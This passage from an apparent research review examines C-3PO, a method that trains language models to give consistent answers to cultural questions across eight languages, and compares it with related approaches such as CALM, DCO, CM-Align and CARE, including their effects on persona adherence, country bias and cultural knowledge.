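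The share of answers that match the list of multiple-choice options fell by four to five points in Llama and Gemma, which suggests that C-3PO did not raise agreement merely by making answers sound more like those options. A drift towards English is harder to rule out. Most of the scoring levels accept an option in any of the eight languages, so a model that answered Greek and Korean questions in English would look more consistent. Gemma's gain disappears at the strictest level, which accepts only options in the language of the question. However, that level can match only 20 to 29% of answers, which leaves little room for a gain to show. The result is therefore a reason to check the language of the answers, but it does not prove that the language changed.

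### Other consensus rules

To compare the consensus rules, Resck and colleagues retrained C-3PO and trained each alternative with the same settings. The last three rows add one component at a time to the soft vote.

| Consensus rule | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (C-3PO, retrained) | 0.387 | 0.505 | 0.669 |
| Strict majority | 0.391 | 0.505 | 0.588 |
| Soft vote | 0.389 | 0.499 | 0.630 |
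| with confidence weighting | 0.385 | 0.499 | 0.647 |
| with hard negatives as well | 0.389 | 0.499 | 0.660 |
| with the margin gate as well | 0.386 | 0.517 | 0.647 |

No rule significantly improved consistency in any model, on multiple choice or on free answers. The only significant changes were Gemma's losses under the strict majority and the basic soft vote. The comparison slightly favours the plurality vote, because the researchers tuned the training settings for it and not for the other rules.

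The soft vote produced 11 to 16% more preference pairs than the plurality vote, but the extra pairs did not improve results, so the questions with tied votes are probably of little use for training.

Under the strict majority, Gemma scored 0.588, close to the untrained model's 0.581, even though it had 88% as many preference pairs as under the plurality vote. Losing the questions that the strict rule removes, which supply many of the corrections, might explain the low score, although the rule removed more of them in Qwen and Llama (324 and 231, against 121 in Gemma) without hurting either. The fall in Gemma's score is several times larger than the changes from retraining alone, so it may well be real, but one run per rule isn't enough to identify the cause.

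### How reliable the differences are

The small number of base questions limits the main comparison. Each κ_S has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so if the two scores were independent, a gain of 0.08 would be a little under two standard deviations of the difference. A paired test would be more precise because both models answered the same questions. Resck and colleagues ran such tests on the free answers but report none for the main multiple-choice scores.

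That uncertainty does not include variation between training runs. The researchers trained each setting once, and a second run would give a somewhat different model. The retrained versions show the size of the difference, with Qwen's score falling by 0.018 and Llama's and Gemma's rising by 0.021 and 0.011. These changes include the effect of rebuilding the preference pairs, whose rejected answers are partly random.

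Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between trained models therefore mean very little. C-3PO's lead over the baselines is larger than that, and it survives the retraining:

| Model | Best baseline | Lead of the original C-3PO | Lead of the retrained C-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Few-shot (0.351) | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Few-shot (0.436) | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Persona prompt (0.618) | 0.040 | 0.051 |

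C-3PO probably makes these models more consistent on questions of this kind than the baselines do, since it had the advantage in three models from three companies and in nearly all the comparisons on free answers. The size of the advantage is much less certain. The result could still be due to a quirk of the questions, because all three models answered the same 79, in the same eight languages used in C-3PO training.

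The comparison omits two alternatives that don't require training the model. A developer could explicitly instruct the model in a prompt that its answer must not depend on the language of the question. A developer could also translate every question into English, have the model answer in English with the persona in place, and translate the answer back. The answers should then agree across languages, apart from translation errors, but the model could no longer draw on anything it has learned only in the user's language.

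## Checks on identity, neutrality and knowledge after training

Training a model to give the same answer in eight languages can make it more consistent but less useful. Resck and colleagues therefore checked whether the trained models still adapted their answers to a stated nationality, whether their answers had shifted towards particular countries, and whether they still knew about everyday life in those countries.

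### Persona adherence

To check identity, the researchers gave each model the eight nationalities in turn and counted how often it chose the option from the matching country. The table shows the percentages.

| Model | Steering, untrained | Persona prompt, untrained | Persona prompt, C-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.6 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7 | 49.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 31.5 | 58.4 | 55.9 |

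With the same persona prompt, consistency across languages rose in all three models, but adherence, or how often a model gives the persona's answer, barely changed in Qwen and fell in the other two. Training therefore did not fix the failure to follow instructions that motivated the method. Resck and colleagues conclude that the consensus mechanism "does not disregard explicit user personas". That is fair for Qwen and roughly fair for Gemma, but only in the sense that training did little to reduce their adherence.

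The consistency and adherence scores also cover different items. Most items offer no answer from the persona's country, and the adherence score evidently leaves those out. Without a persona, the untrained models choose a given country's answer in 8 to 9% of cases, on average across the eight countries. Steered models behave almost like models without a persona but score about 30% on adherence. These figures are compatible if the persona's country is among the options in about 28% of items. Random guessing would then score 25%, so steering did little better than chance.

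Much of the gain in consistency may therefore come from the other 72% of items, which have no Mexican answer for a Mexican persona to choose, so agreement between languages does not help a Mexican user. A more useful measure would be how often a model gives the persona's answer in all eight languages, but Resck and colleagues do not report this.

The published figures also don't break adherence down by language. In eight of the 64 combinations of nationality and language, such as a Mexican persona in Spanish, the two match, so the language already points to the right country. If training weakened the influence of language, adherence might fall in those eight and rise in the other 56, with little change in the average. That would be a partial success, and the published figures can't rule it out.

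A model can't follow a persona if it doesn't know the country's customs. The knowledge check described below uses English questions that name the country. Before training, the models scored 14 to 20 points higher on that check than on adherence for the same eight countries. Training barely changed the gap, which was 15 to 19 points afterward. Part of the gap comes from language, since the adherence test includes Greek and Persian prompts. Llama's knowledge and adherence fell by similar amounts, so its lower adherence may reflect lost knowledge more than a new tendency to ignore the persona.

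### Other ways to state an identity

The check uses only one wording, which tells the model it is a person from the country. Wedgwood and colleagues give an example where the wording shouldn't matter. A 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive whether the model plays her, advises her or answers a question about her.

On questions about values, the wording of the prompt did affect the model's answers. The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each prompt moved the answers from those the model gave in English with no country stated. Saying that the user was from a country moved them by 0.15 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model, while asking the model to answer as a person from that country moved them by 0.19 to 0.22.

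With a weaker cue, the language of the prompt and whatever default the consensus has reinforced can influence the answer more. Assistants usually learn where a user is from through a profile or a passing remark, so weaker cues are more common in practice than the wording that was tested. C-3PO was not tested on them and could have done better or worse.

### Selection rates by country

Resck and colleagues checked neutrality using prompts with no persona. They used BLEnD's labels, which record the country each option came from, to count how often each model chose options from each of the sixteen countries and regions. They also counted choices of made-up options, which had a seventeenth label.

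No country's rate changed by more than 1.2 percentage points after training, which is about 38 of the 3,128 answers. The standard deviation across countries also changed very little. The table also shows the US share of the consensus answers, which is up to 4.1 points higher than the untrained model's.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of answers, untrained (%) | 10.20 | 11.41 | 13.55 |
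| US share of consensus answers (%) | 14.30 | 13.65 | 17.28 |
| US share of answers, C-3PO (%) | 11.25 | 12.02 | 12.44 |
| Standard deviation between countries, untrained | 2.44 | 2.82 | 3.31 |
| Standard deviation between countries, C-3PO | 2.64 | 2.84 | 3.15 |

The researchers' main table also gives the average selection rate, which is between 5.77% and 5.88% for every model and method. This average cannot reveal bias, because the seventeen rates add up to a model's share of valid answers whatever the model prefers. The average is therefore always close to 100/17, or 5.88%.

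Resck and colleagues read the results as evidence that the American lean of the consensus answers does not carry over to the trained models. But the models may not have moved far enough towards the consensus for the lean to show. Qwen's κ_S rose by just under 0.1, about 14% of the distance to perfect agreement. If its answers also moved 14% of the way towards the consensus answers, its US share would rise by only 0.6 points, and it rose by 1.05. This estimate is rough, because the consensus answers come from the training questions and the rates from the test questions. Gemma's US share also fell. Still, more effective training would bring a model closer to the consensus and probably raise its US share.

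### Why steady rates are a weak test

The selection rates pool all eight languages, so they can fail to show the change that matters most to users who state no nationality. On a test with eight options per question, one from each country, a model that always gives the local answer (Mexican in Spanish, Korean in Korean) would choose each country's answer 12.5% of the time. So would a model that gives the Mexican answer to an eighth of the questions, the Korean answer to another eighth, and so on, whatever the language. Training that turned the first model into the second would remove all localisation without changing the rates.

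A country's rate also depends on how often its answers are on offer. Mor-Lan and colleagues avoid both problems in their measure of US bias, which they calculate separately for each language $L$:

$$B_{US}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathbb{1}[A_{US}(q)\in M(q,L)]-\frac{1}{|Q|\,|C_L|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c\in C_L}\mathbb{1}[A_{US}(q)=A(q,c)].$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, $M(q,L)$ the model's response to question $q$ in language $L$, $C_L$ the countries associated with $L$, and $A(q,c)$ the correct answer in country $c$. The first term is how often the model gives the US answer. The second is how often that answer is also correct in a country where people speak $L$. A positive result means the model gives the US answer more often than local facts can explain.

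In a multiple-choice test, the second term could be the rate expected by chance. If about 28% of items include an American answer, which is the average for the eight countries, random choice would select an American answer 7% of the time. Gemma's 12.44% after training would then still be a clear lean towards the United States, so a test for new bias can miss old bias that C-3PO leaves in place.

Country labels cause another difficulty, because customs overlap. Myung and colleagues found that the pairs of places in BLEnD with the most similar answers were Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. After training, Gemma's US rate fell by 1.1 points and its UK rate rose by 1.0, which may barely be a cultural shift. Mor-Lan and colleagues instead count an answer towards every country where it is correct.

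A single measure of spread can also miss one bias growing while another shrinks. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions treated countries that share a language more evenly than their base versions did, but favoured the United States more. Measuring only how Spanish answers divide between Mexico, Spain and Argentina would have shown an improvement and missed the shift towards the United States.

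### Cultural knowledge

The last check tests whether training damaged the models' knowledge. Resck and colleagues used about 6,600 of BLEnD's original multiple-choice questions, drawn only from base questions in the test set so that none had appeared in training. They scored the eight countries in their training data separately from BLEnD's other eight places. The table shows accuracy in percent.

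| Model | Training countries, untrained | Training countries, C-3PO | Other places, untrained | Other places, C-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.7 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.7 | 71.1 | 65.7 | 63.3 |

Qwen barely changed, and Gemma lost 1.6 and 2.4 points. Llama lost 7.8 and 5.5 points, and both drops were statistically significant. Guessing would score 25%, so Llama lost about a sixth of its margin over chance on the training countries.

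Resck and colleagues did not pair any of the other eight places with a training language, but these places' answers appeared among the options in the training questions and made up about 28% of the consensus answers. The results for these places are therefore weak evidence of what happens to a country that is missing from the training data altogether.

### What an English test leaves out

BLEnD's multiple-choice questions exist only in English, and each one names the place it asks about. The extended version that Ousidhoum and colleagues released in 2026 keeps that format. The knowledge check therefore doesn't test the other seven languages or show what a model does when it has to work out the country for itself. Mor-Lan and colleagues compare naming the country to consulting an oracle, because it tells the model whose customs are relevant before it answers.

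English is also where consensus training should do relatively little harm. Qwen's training data, for instance, corrects the model's Greek answers far more often than its English ones. Resck and colleagues already had most of what they needed for a check in the local languages, because BLEnD's short-answer questions name the country in its own language and they had translated the options.

Results from a different training method show why such a check matters. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) started from the same Llama model. They compared its answers in English and a local language, then trained it on the answers from whichever language gave more stable ones. They tested the trained model on BLEnD's short-answer questions in English and in the local languages. The table shows some of the scores.

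| Questions about | English, untrained | English, trained | Local language, untrained | Local language, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 62.66 | 66.46 | 60.13 | 55.70 |
| South Korea | 52.00 | 59.37 | 53.68 | 52.21 |
| Indonesia | 55.42 | 61.67 | 53.12 | 51.04 |
| Mexico | 58.46 | 65.76 | 63.88 | 69.31 |
| All 16 places (average) | 53.56 | 58.93 | 45.72 | 45.87 |

English scores rose for every place, but local-language scores fell for nine of the fourteen places where the local language isn't English. For China, testing only in English would have shown a gain in knowledge, even though the model's answers in Chinese got worse. Soegeng and colleagues attribute the losses in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese to how little of their training data was in those languages. Their method differs too much from C-3PO for these numbers to apply to it, but Llama's knowledge in English is clearly a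 poor guide to its knowledge in other languages.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a weaker pattern of the same kind. They trained three models to rank possible answers in the same order in every language, using only questions whose answers don't depend on culture. Then they asked BLEnD's short-answer questions without naming the country. Accuracy fell more often in the other languages than in English. In the worst case, a small Gemma 3 model lost 4.28 points in the other languages, from a starting average of 48.55%, and 0.88 points in English. A correct answer had to match the country that the language suggested, so some of the loss may have come from the models localising their answers less, without losing the knowledge itself.

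The format of the questions may also matter, because a model may still recognise the right answer in a list when it no longer produces it unaided. C-3PO's knowledge check tests only recognition. Qi and colleagues found no systematic loss on GeoMLAMA, a cultural test in which the model ranks a fixed set of answers. On the questions whose answers differ between English and Chinese or Persian speakers, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Myung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98, across countries, between multiple-choice scores and scores on English short answers, so models do best on much the same countries in both formats. Damage from training may still not show up equally in both.

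### Llama's losses and the soft consensus

Resck and colleagues hypothesize that Llama lost the most because its answers adapt to the prompt language more strongly than those of the other two models, so training it to give a shared answer has to override more of that adaptation. They suggest that this disturbs internal representations that the model also needs for personas and cultural knowledge. Llama also officially supports only two of the eight languages, whereas Qwen supports more than 29 languages in all. Llama is much smaller than Gemma, but size can't be the main reason, because Qwen is smaller still and lost almost nothing.

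The training settings may have contributed too, since only Llama combined the highest rank with the most passes through the training data.

Llama did much better with the full soft-consensus version, which weighs the model's probabilities instead of counting votes, rejects each language's second choice and drops close calls:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | C-3PO | C-3PO with soft consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
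| Persona adherence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| Knowledge, training countries | 69.8 | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| Knowledge, other places | 62.2 | 56.7 | 60.3 |

The soft version recovered about three quarters of the lost adherence and two thirds to three quarters of the lost knowledge, with no significant change in consistency. It used the same rank and number of passes, and only 6% fewer preference pairs, so neither those settings alone nor the amount of data can explain the original losses.

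The C-3PO scores in this table come from the original run, and Resck and colleagues report no adherence or knowledge scores for the version they retrained to compare consensus rules. Some of the recovery could be chance variation between runs, although a difference of nearly six points on the training countries would be large for chance alone. They also didn't test how each of the soft version's three changes affects knowledge separately, so a developer can't tell which of them to copy.

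The soft consensus slightly improved Qwen's knowledge of the training countries, which makes it a promising repair for a model that loses a lot of knowledge. It did not change Gemma's scores, so Gemma's smaller losses remained.

### Invalid answers after training

Llama also became worse at answering in the required format. The share of test items on which it gave an invalid answer in at least one language rose from 2.8% to 11.8% without a persona in the prompt, and from 7.5% to 14.6% with one. Without a persona, the increases were much smaller in Qwen (from 1.3% to 2.0%) and Gemma (from 1.0% to 3.1%).

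Format errors may explain part of Llama's apparent loss of knowledge. This is an inference from the figures, and Resck and colleagues do not discuss it. The knowledge questions require the same format as the test set, so a model that knows the answer but writes it incorrectly would presumably lose the point. Of the three models, Qwen had the smallest rise in invalid answers and the smallest loss of knowledge, and Llama had the largest of each.

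It is uncertain how much of the trained Llama's 7.8-point drop on the English knowledge questions comes from format errors. Counted individually, only about 1.9% of its answers on the test set were invalid, up from 0.4%. If the rate was the same on the English knowledge questions, format errors would account for less than two of the lost points. But invalid answers may be more common in English than in other languages, and the published figures for groups of languages are consistent with an English rate of up to about 9%. Rescoring the knowledge questions using only the valid answers would show how much of the drop comes from format errors. This is worth doing because a developer can fix format errors with a program that accepts more answer formats, while lost knowledge needs different training.

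Format errors probably explain little of the drop in persona adherence. If the affected items average about as many invalid answers as they do without a persona, the increase in format errors accounts for roughly one of the 6.8 points that Llama lost.

### Training without a persona

Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where an explicit persona defines the expected culture, but none of C-3PO's training prompts contains one. If someone asks the trained model in Korean about a typical breakfast without saying where they live, it is therefore more likely than before training to give the answer it would have given in other languages.

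C-3PO trains only small matrices added to the original weights, so developers could limit this side effect by loading them only when a prompt states an identity. The original model would handle all other prompts. Users who state a nationality would get more consistent answers, but those answers would not fit their nationality any better.

A more direct remedy would be to put personas into the training prompts. The vote across the eight languages would then be on what a Mexican, for example, would answer, and it would still require no answer key. An American default would be less likely to win, because the prompts in every language would specify a Mexican persona. Covering eight nationalities would take eight times as many prompts, and a model with little knowledge of Mexico could still give the same stereotype in every language. Resck and colleagues report no such experiment, so it is unknown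 whether this would raise adherence along with consistency.

### Misuse and audits

Resck and colleagues warn that consistency training could also be used to suppress legitimate cultural differences, for instance by "imposing one culture's answers across all languages". C-3PO takes its preferred answers from the model itself, but a developer could substitute a chosen country's answers and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The substitution would not show up in κ_S, which measures only agreement.

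The researchers recommend auditing how a model's answers are distributed across countries before deployment. Such an audit would detect a model that favours one country overall, but it could miss a narrower intervention. If a developer changed the answers to one question in fifty, perhaps those on a few national holidays, the chosen country's overall rate would rise by at most two points. That is less than the 2.3 points by which few-shot prompting unintentionally lowered Gemma's rate for Mexico. To detect a targeted change, auditors would need separate rates for each language, topic and stated nationality, calculated from far more than 79 base questions.

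## Other ways to build training data across languages and cultures

C-3PO takes its preferred answers from a vote among the model's own responses, and on neutral questions nobody can check whether the winning answer is right. Other researchers take preferred answers from English, from a round trip through another language, from whichever language gives more stable answers, or from people's ratings. They developed several of these methods for questions with an answer key, so their results can show whether training for agreement also makes a model more accurate.

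### Votes on factual questions

CALM, by Wang and colleagues, is the closest of these methods to C-3PO. It also takes a vote across languages and then applies DPO, but it uses medical and commonsense questions that have a correct answer. The model answers each question several times in each language, explaining its reasoning each time. The researchers pair each losing response with a winning one translated into the losing response's language. Unlike C-3PO, CALM builds no pairs from answers that already match the vote.

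On X-CSQA, a set of commonsense questions in six languages, CALM raised the consistency of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 57.7 to 61.1. Accuracy rose in all six languages, by about four points on average. Chinese gained 5.5 points, while English, which was already the strongest, gained only 1.0.

The votes were often wrong, but this did surprisingly little harm. When the researchers kept only the pairs whose preferred answer was correct, Chinese accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 57.6% with all the pairs, though the smaller amount of training data may explain the difference. They suggest that a response can show a good grasp of the question even when its final answer is wrong. C-3PO's preferred answers are only option letters, so a model can't learn anything else from a wrong one.

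### English answers as the reference

Models usually perform best in English, so many methods treat a model's English answers as the standard for its other languages. Because a single English answer may be wrong, *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each prompt thirty times in English and keeps the answer that agrees best with the rest. It chooses this answer by a vote on the final number for mathematics and by comparing the answers' meanings for open-ended requests. In every other language, the response closest to the English reference becomes the preferred answer and the most distant one becomes the rejected answer.

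CM-Align raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 58.8% to 65.1% on mathematics problems in ten languages. Accuracy reached only 62.0% when the reference was a randomly chosen English answer, so about half the gain came from choosing the reference well. Accuracy in Swahili rose by ten points even though the training data contained no Swahili.

Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, compare answers inside the model instead. In the middle layers, answers to the same question have similar activations whatever their language, so the researchers use that similarity as a reward:

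$$r(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h(y),h(e_i)\big).$$

Here $y$ is an answer in a language such as Russian, $e_1,\dots,e_N$ are ten English answers to the same prompt, and $h$ gives the middle-layer activations. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. Answers with high and low rewards become the preference pairs for DPO.

An answer can most easily resemble an English answer by being in English, so the full method also checks the last layer, where languages separate, and lowers the reward of answers that look more like English than like the intended language. Without this check, the share of Spanish prompts that Llama-3-8B answered in Spanish fell from 75% to less than 1% after two rounds of training. With the check, it rose to 90%, and the model's average win rate against GPT-4-Turbo across five languages rose from 12.3% to 19.1%.

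The failure did not show in the scores on a second benchmark, where GPT-4o graded answers to Russian prompts. The version without the check scored 8.18 out of 10 and the full method 7.96, even though only 30% of the answers from the version without the check were in Russian. This is another reason to check which language Gemma's free answers were in after C-3PO training.

An English reference is a reasonable choice for mathematics but a poor one for local customs. If someone asks in Korean what children eat at nursery, both methods would favor the Korean answer that most resembles the English one, and could reject an answer naming a local snack because it differs. Neither study tests this separately, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that similarity inside the model may miss culturally grounded meanings.

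### Translating there and back

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, need neither a vote nor a fixed reference language. They start from a round trip: translate the prompt into a second language, let the model answer there, and translate the answer back. If $\rho$ is the original model and $\tau(b\mid a)$ the probability that a translator turns $a$ into $b$, the round trip gives answer $y_1$ to prompt $x_1$ with probability

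$$p_1(y_1\mid x_1)=\sum_{x_2,\,y_2}\tau(y_1\mid y_2)\,\rho(y_2\mid x_2)\,\tau(x_2\mid x_1).$$

A consistent model would give the same answers directly as it does by this detour. The training objective rewards answers that are likely under the round trip and penalises distance from the original model. For the first language, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)-\beta_1\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log p_1(y\mid x_1)\big],$$

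where $\pi$ is the model in training and the first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it has moved from the original. The best solution is a weighted product of the original model and the round trip:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x_1)\propto\rho(y\mid x_1)\;p_1(y\mid x_1)^{\beta_1}.$$

The second language has its own round trip and weight, $\beta_2$. Increasing these weights moves the model further from where it started, the opposite of the effect of increasing $\beta$ in DPO.

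The two languages end up consistent if $\beta_1\beta_2=1$ and translation is perfect, so that every question and answer has exactly one counterpart. To see why, write $a$ for the original probability of an answer in the first language and $b$ for that of its counterpart in the second. After training, the two probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_1^*\propto a\,b^{\beta_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_2^*\propto b\,a^{\beta_2}.$$

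Raising the second expression to the power $\beta_1$ gives $b^{\beta_1}a^{\beta_1\beta_2}$, which equals the first when $\beta_1\beta_2=1$. The two languages then rank the answers in the same order. If both weights are 1, the probabilities are also identical. Otherwise, the model is more confident in one language than in the other.

Optimising this objective directly would require generating new answers from the model at every step. Direct consistency optimisation (DCO) avoids this by using the objective's known solution as a target. It takes existing questions and candidate answers in both languages and fits the model's score for each answer to $\log\rho+\beta_1\log p_1$. Like C-3PO, it doesn't need labels for which answer is correct.

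Perfect translation is a strong assumption for cultural questions. The Swahili word "ugali", for a stiff maize dish, might become "maize porridge" in English and then be translated back as "uji", a thin porridge that people drink. The round trip would then lower the probability of the local answer only because English has no exact word for it.

### DCO and CALM on the same questions

Liu and colleagues compared DCO with their own version of CALM on MMMLU, a test of general knowledge, in twelve languages. They measured consistency with RankC, which compares how two languages rank all $M$ candidate answers:

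$$\mathrm{RankC}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\,\frac{|T_1^j\cap T_2^j|}{j},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{M-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{M-k}}.$$

$T_1^j$ and $T_2^j$ are the top $j$ answers in each language, and the fraction is the share of those answers that the two languages have in common. With four options, the first choice carries 64% of the weight. RankC does not correct for chance, so two random rankings of four options would score about 0.38 on average, while $\kappa_S$ would be about zero.

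The table shows the change in points from the untrained model, with RankC multiplied by 100.

| Model | RankC, CALM | RankC, DCO | Non-English accuracy, CALM | Non-English accuracy, DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.0 | +9.4 | −5.0 | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.2 | +10.6 | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.3 | +2.7 | −1.1 | +1.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +1.4 | +5.3 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

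RankC slightly favours DCO because DCO trains the probabilities behind the whole ranking, while CALM trains only the top answer. DCO also did better on accuracy, which is the fairer comparison. For Llama, DCO raised accuracy by 7.6 points, close to the 8.8 points from ordinary DPO with the correct answers as targets.

Liu and colleagues attribute CALM's losses to noisy votes. If the model answers correctly in two languages and wrongly in a third, the correct answer wins two votes to one. If two more languages are added in which the model guesses at random among four options, there is a one in sixteen chance that both guesses match the wrong answer, which then wins three votes to two. CALM would then train the model to give the wrong answer in the two languages where it had been right.

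Multiplying the probabilities across languages makes the result less sensitive to guesses. If the model gives each of the four options 25% in one language, that language multiplies every option by the same number and doesn't affect the result. This helps only if a model is less certain when it is wrong, as Qwen2.5-14B was. The average entropy of its answers was 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong.

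Noisy votes don't fully explain these results, though the objection is sound in principle. Liu and colleagues attribute the noise to Swahili and Yoruba, but they left both languages out of this run. Weak performance in the remaining languages could also produce noise. But if a model followed the vote on every question, its accuracy in each language would match the vote's, which is usually higher than the average accuracy across individual languages. Wrong votes should therefore do the most harm in the strongest languages, but Llama lost only 2.2 points in English.

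The preference pairs may be part of the problem. CALM's pairs always reject the model's own answer, and DPO can satisfy such a pair without making the preferred answer more likely. Wang and colleagues tested a version that also trained on explanations, and accuracy improved in every language. Liu and colleagues describe only pairs of answers. C-3PO also uses answers without explanations, but most of its pairs reinforce the model's existing answers, which might protect it from such losses.

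### English, Swahili and the direction of change

The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine which language changes more. In an invented example, a model chooses among answers A, B and C to the same question in English, with weight $\beta_1$, and Swahili, with weight $\beta_2$. All three settings in the table below satisfy $\beta_1\beta_2=1$.

| Setting | English: A / B / C (%) | Swahili: A / B / C (%) |
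|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 / 30 / 10 | 20 / 50 / 30 |
| Equal weights (1 and 1) | 40 / 50 / 10 | 40 / 50 / 10 |
| English as the anchor (0.1 and 10) | 58 / 32 / 10 | 99.8 / 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Swahili as the anchor (10 and 0.1) | 0.0 / 99.8 / 0.2 | 22 / 51 / 27 |

In every setting, the model ranks the answers in the same order in both languages, but the top answer depends on the setting. With English as the anchor, the model switches to A in Swahili and almost stops giving B, its original top answer in that language. If B was the local custom, training has made the model consistent but has nearly removed the local answer.

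Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on MMMLU, where the model was much weaker in Swahili than in English.

| Setting | RankC (49.4 before) | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English as the anchor | 56.6 | Slightly up | +4.2 |
| Swahili as the anchor | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |

With English as the anchor, training changed 19% of the English answers and 54% of the Swahili ones. With Swahili as the anchor, it changed 34% and 45%, respectively. The most consistent of the three settings also lost the most accuracy, so choosing by RankC score would have picked the worst one. With Yoruba and equal weights, RankC also rose by more than eleven points, while accuracy fell by 15.9 points in English and 1.2 in Yoruba.

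Anchoring on the language in which the model is more accurate makes sense for general knowledge, and for questions about life in Tanzania that language might be Swahili. But each weight applies to every question in a language, so a developer would have to sort the questions by topic and train with different weights for each topic. Liu and colleagues did not test this or evaluate their models on any cultural benchmark.

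They do warn that enforcing consistency too strictly "risks erasing legitimate language-specific and culture-specific variation". Keeping cultural questions out of the training data may not prevent this. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 microeconomics questions, consistency also rose by ten to eleven points in anatomy, medical genetics and mathematics. If the effect spreads that easily between academic subjects, it could also spread to cultural questions, such as those about breakfasts and holidays. Qi and colleagues found losses on BLEnD after training only on questions that don't depend on culture, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

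### The more stable language

Soegeng and colleagues let the anchor vary from question to question. They have Llama 3.1 8B write questions about named countries, which it then answers several times in English and in the country's language. For each language, they compute how similar the $N$ answers are to one another:

$$C=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of answer $i$. The language with the higher score counts as the stronger one. Its most typical answer, translated into the weaker language, becomes the target.

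The training examples are short dialogues instead of preference pairs. Each contains a question in the weaker language, an answer the model gave in that language, a critique of that answer, and the target answer as the correction.

The format of the training examples accounts for part of the method's gain on BLEnD's English questions. Average accuracy rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, but it still reached 55.9% when the researchers chose the target answer at random. The four local languages in which the model was already weakest all lost ground, even as scores for the same places rose in English:

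| Place and language | English questions | Local-language questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 40.7 → 44.7 | 4.2 → 1.7 |
| Assam (Assamese) | 42.6 → 47.4 | 16.6 → 13.4 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 35.4 → 38.9 | 24.6 → 21.3 |
| West Java (Sundanese) | 37.6 → 45.2 | 28.6 → 25.1 |

Soegeng and colleagues blame a lack of training data. Of the 5,007 cultural examples, Assam and West Java had only one each, and Northern Nigeria had 72. But China had 883, and its results in Chinese still got worse, so scarcity can't be the only cause.

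Stability is also an imperfect sign of knowledge, because a model may give similar answers every time if it has a single stereotype about the place. Still, choosing the source language for each question suits culture better than always preferring English, because neither English nor the local language is always the better source.

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) searched the web for answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Searches in the local language found better material on proverbs, slang, opinions and culture-specific things such as dishes, while English searches did better on social norms and everyday common sense. One question was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film or the trailers start. Local people rarely write such things down, but foreigners ask about them.

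### Ratings from native speakers and from countries

CARE is a collection of 3,490 cultural questions with answers from nine language models. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fit local expectations. For each question, the highest- and lowest-rated answers form a preference pair for DPO. The table shows average scores in each culture's language before and after training. GPT-4o gave these scores, which agreed closely with those of the native speakers.

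| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models need some cultural knowledge before preference training can help them. Mistral's small gains fit this conclusion, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and improved more than any other model. The raters' cultural knowledge mattered in any case. Llama reached at most 4.16 in Chinese when trained on a general preference set, although these sets often contained more pairs.

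Only two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers produced the main ratings. Other native speakers who rated a sample agreed with them closely, partly because the researchers had left out highly controversial topics. The remaining questions of opinion are milder, and a good answer to them can describe a disagreement. For example, the reference answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't. Voting among multiple-choice options can't favor this kind of answer.

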